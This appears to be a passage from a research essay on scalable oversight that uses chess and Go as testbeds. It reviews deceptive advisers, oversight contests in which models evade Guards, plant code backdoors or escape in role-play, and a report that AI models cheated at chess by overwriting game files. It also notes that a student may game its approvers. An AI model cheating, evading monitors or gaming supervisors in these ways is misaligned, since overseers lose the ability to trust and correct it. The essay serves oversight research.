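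Players improved most on the first move in each game that departed from every earlier recorded game. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves also improved, by 0.60 points, but the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game had reached a position the players had never seen. Better training or stronger competition could also have contributed, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* suggests that the programs helped. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not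 improve significantly, while their peers did.

An error model fitted to professional Go games from before 2016 would exaggerate some of the mistakes professionals make now. Developers who rely on a model of supervisors' errors would likewise have to keep refitting it as the supervisors learn, and each refit would require new answers to compare with the supervisors' judgements.

### Taking advice from a stronger player

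A human model can also help to choose advice that a person is able to use. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a model on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict both a player's next move and the result of the game. Their assistant could occasionally replace the player's move with its own. It looked for the move $a$ in position $s$ with the largest value of

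$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) - V_H(s)$$

where $V_H(s)$ is the player's expected score if they continue as usual, and $Q_H(s,a)$ is their expected score if the assistant plays $a$ and the player then continues alone.

Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but the player would probably mishandle what follows and score only 45% on average. A quieter move gives a smaller advantage, but the player would average 60% after it. Stockfish ranks the sacrifice first, while the assistant plays the quiet move.

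In a study with 20 people and 600 games, the assistant helped weak and intermediate players more than one based on Stockfish did, and helped strong players about as much. This is good evidence that a model of human decisions can make assistance more useful to people, and that the strongest player is not always the best adviser. But the assistant imposed its moves, so the players never had to decide whether to trust it.

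A small trial called *Deception Chess* tested how a weaker player decides which stronger advisers to trust. A player rated very roughly 800 to 900 played against a computer with advice from three stronger players, the best of them rated around 1500 or 1600. He knew that two of the advisers were trying to make him lose. He won, but he was 70% confident that one of those two was the honest adviser.

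That liar had given mostly good advice to gain trust, planning to betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed first. He once argued against a move he thought was excellent by inventing a danger to the queen. The danger was real, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake. A superhuman liar would be unlikely to make this error, and one game between people a few hundred rating points apart is weak evidence about such a liar. The trial does show that someone can get a good result without knowing whom to trust.

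Counting correct decisions is therefore an incomplete test of supervision. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything will be very accurate if the AI is usually truthful. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

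Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer when the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to a wrong answer when the AI argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference (ASD) is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero, so the AI gains nothing by being honest.

New systems could make larger trials possible. Monroe and colleagues note that even experts often cannot follow an engine's reasoning. Two projects from October 2026, however, explain strong moves in words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* compares two moves by describing what becomes true after one but not the other. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* presents QUEEN, a language model that gives reasons for the moves it chooses. Researchers could have such systems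 argue for good and bad moves and measure whether weaker players can tell them apart, since an explanation that makes good advice more convincing might do the same for bad advice.

### Oversight as a contest

In *Deception Chess*, the player and the liars needed different skills. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured such skills separately. They described oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch or stop bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They had many language models play both roles against each other, and gave each model one Elo rating for each role.

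They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model can play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once there is nothing more to gain. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the four main games, they used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

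| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Models with more general ability were better debate judges but hardly more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did, mainly because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

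All four estimates allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Adding steps makes each contest more even but adds chances to fail.

For example, suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. If general ability improves both roles equally, their formula gives:

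| Steps | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A four-step chain succeeds much more often than a single step, but it still fails two times in three. Without the Guard's initial advantage, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Adding steps therefore helps when overseeing is easier than escaping, but it cannot make up for a task on which the overseer is at a disadvantage.

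The percentages can't be used to predict how well human supervision would work. No people took part, and the Houdinis followed instructions to deceive rather than learning through training which deceptions work. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make mistakes at later steps more likely. The first overseer in a real chain would be a person, and nobody has measured a person's rating as a Guard on this scale.

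### A test of transfer

A convincing test of transfer would combine several conditions that existing experiments usually meet only separately.

| Kind of experiment | Real human supervisors? | System better than supervisors? | Ground truth? | Optimised against supervisors? | Goal given or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | Rarely | Usually | Yes | Little | Given |
| Approval before and after preference training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Given |
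| People judging debates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Given |
| Debate training with an AI judge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Given |
| Building houses with an assistant | Yes, as partners | No | Yes, the blueprint | No | Inferred |
| Consistency checks in chess | No, only human rules | Yes | Not needed | No, but searches for failures | Given |
| Oversight contests between AI models | No | Yes | Mostly | No, only instructed to deceive | Given |

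Chess could supply everything except an unknown goal. The following test is an illustration, not an account of work anybody has done.

1. Players rated 1200, 1600 and 2000 each look at positions with two possible moves and choose the better one. A separate team selects pairs with a clear answer, from endgame tables or a long engine search, and keeps the answers. It makes the positions hard enough that every group is often wrong.
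2. The researchers receive the answers only for the positions that the two lower groups labelled. They fit an error model that predicts how likely a label is to be wrong from the position, the player's rating and the time spent.
3. They apply this model to the 2000-rated players' labels without seeing the correct answers, and turn each label into a probability that one move is better.
4. They train one copy of a stronger student on the raw labels and another on the corrected ones. The team with the answers trains a third copy on the true labels.
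5. That team scores all three copies once on new positions. Repeated scoring could reveal the answers, as it did in Anthropic's automated search for weak-to-strong methods.
6. The researchers then reward the student for choosing moves that the 2000-rated players are likely to approve. The players judge the moves it learns to make, and the researchers correct these new labels with the same error model, then repeat the training and scoring.

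The lower groups represent tasks where people's mistakes can still be measured, and the 2000-rated group represents tasks where they can't. The student could be a superhuman network such as Leela's, so that it really is stronger than the players. Step 6 matters most because the student may learn to find moves that look strong to a 2000-rated player but lose to a reply the player overlooks.

Suppose the student scores 78% with raw labels and 90% with true ones. A score of 87% with corrected labels would recover three quarters of the difference. With 2,000 test positions, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. If the student already scored close to 90% with raw labels, the test could not show that correction helps.

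The researchers should also train a student on labels corrected with a single average error rate for the 2000-rated players, estimated from the lower-rated groups. This would show whether the full model can identify which labels are wrong or only estimate how many are.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The full correction clearly helps before and after step 6, and beats the average error rate | Supports transfer to stronger players and to a system optimised against them |
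| It helps before step 6 but not afterwards | The model describes ordinary mistakes but not the ones training searches for |
| It helps no more than the average error rate | The model predicts how often people are wrong, but not usefully where |
| It does not help, although the model predicts the errors of new players rated 1200 and 1600 | The model does not extend to more skilled players |
| It makes the student worse than raw labels do | Counts against using the correction at all |

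A good result should also hold for other students and other kinds of position. The error model's boldest prediction would be the share of the student's approved moves after step 6 that are mistakes. If the model predicted 20% and the engine found 45%, the model would have failed where developers would most want to rely on it, even if the student's overall score had risen.

### What a game leaves out

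In a test based on a game such as chess, everyone agrees that the better move is the one more likely to win. An error model therefore never has to distinguish a player's mistakes from moves that serve a different goal, which is the hardest part of reward inference. Researchers could make the test harder by secretly asking some players to aim for a draw or avoid exchanging queens, and requiring the system to infer each player's goal. Even then, the goals would come from a list the researchers had written, and each player would know exactly what their own goal was.

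The rules of a game also stay the same however strong the engine becomes. A superhuman chess program chooses from the same legal moves as a person, whereas a system that designs drugs can create options that nobody has considered. A model of which threats a chess player overlooks would be little help in predicting what a person will miss about such an option.

Chess players normally cannot influence how the game is scored either. A losing move loses however well the player argues for it, whereas an AI system doing safety research might help to write the tests used to judge its successor. Even in chess, the experimenters have to prevent players from tampering with the game. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade Research told AI models to play against a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. In that study, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 readily cheated by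 overwriting the game's files or using Stockfish to choose their moves. The illustrative test would likewise need to keep the answers on a computer that the student could not reach.

Because a game removes so many difficulties, failure there would be more informative than success. If an error model could not extend from players rated 1600 to players rated 2000, even with a known goal and fixed rules, we would have little reason to trust it with research plans. But some failures might be peculiar to chess, where one overlooked detail can reverse the value of a move. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models trained by very weak supervisors recovered less of their full ability in chess than on language questions, so a correction that fails in chess could still work for judgements that depend less on a single detail.
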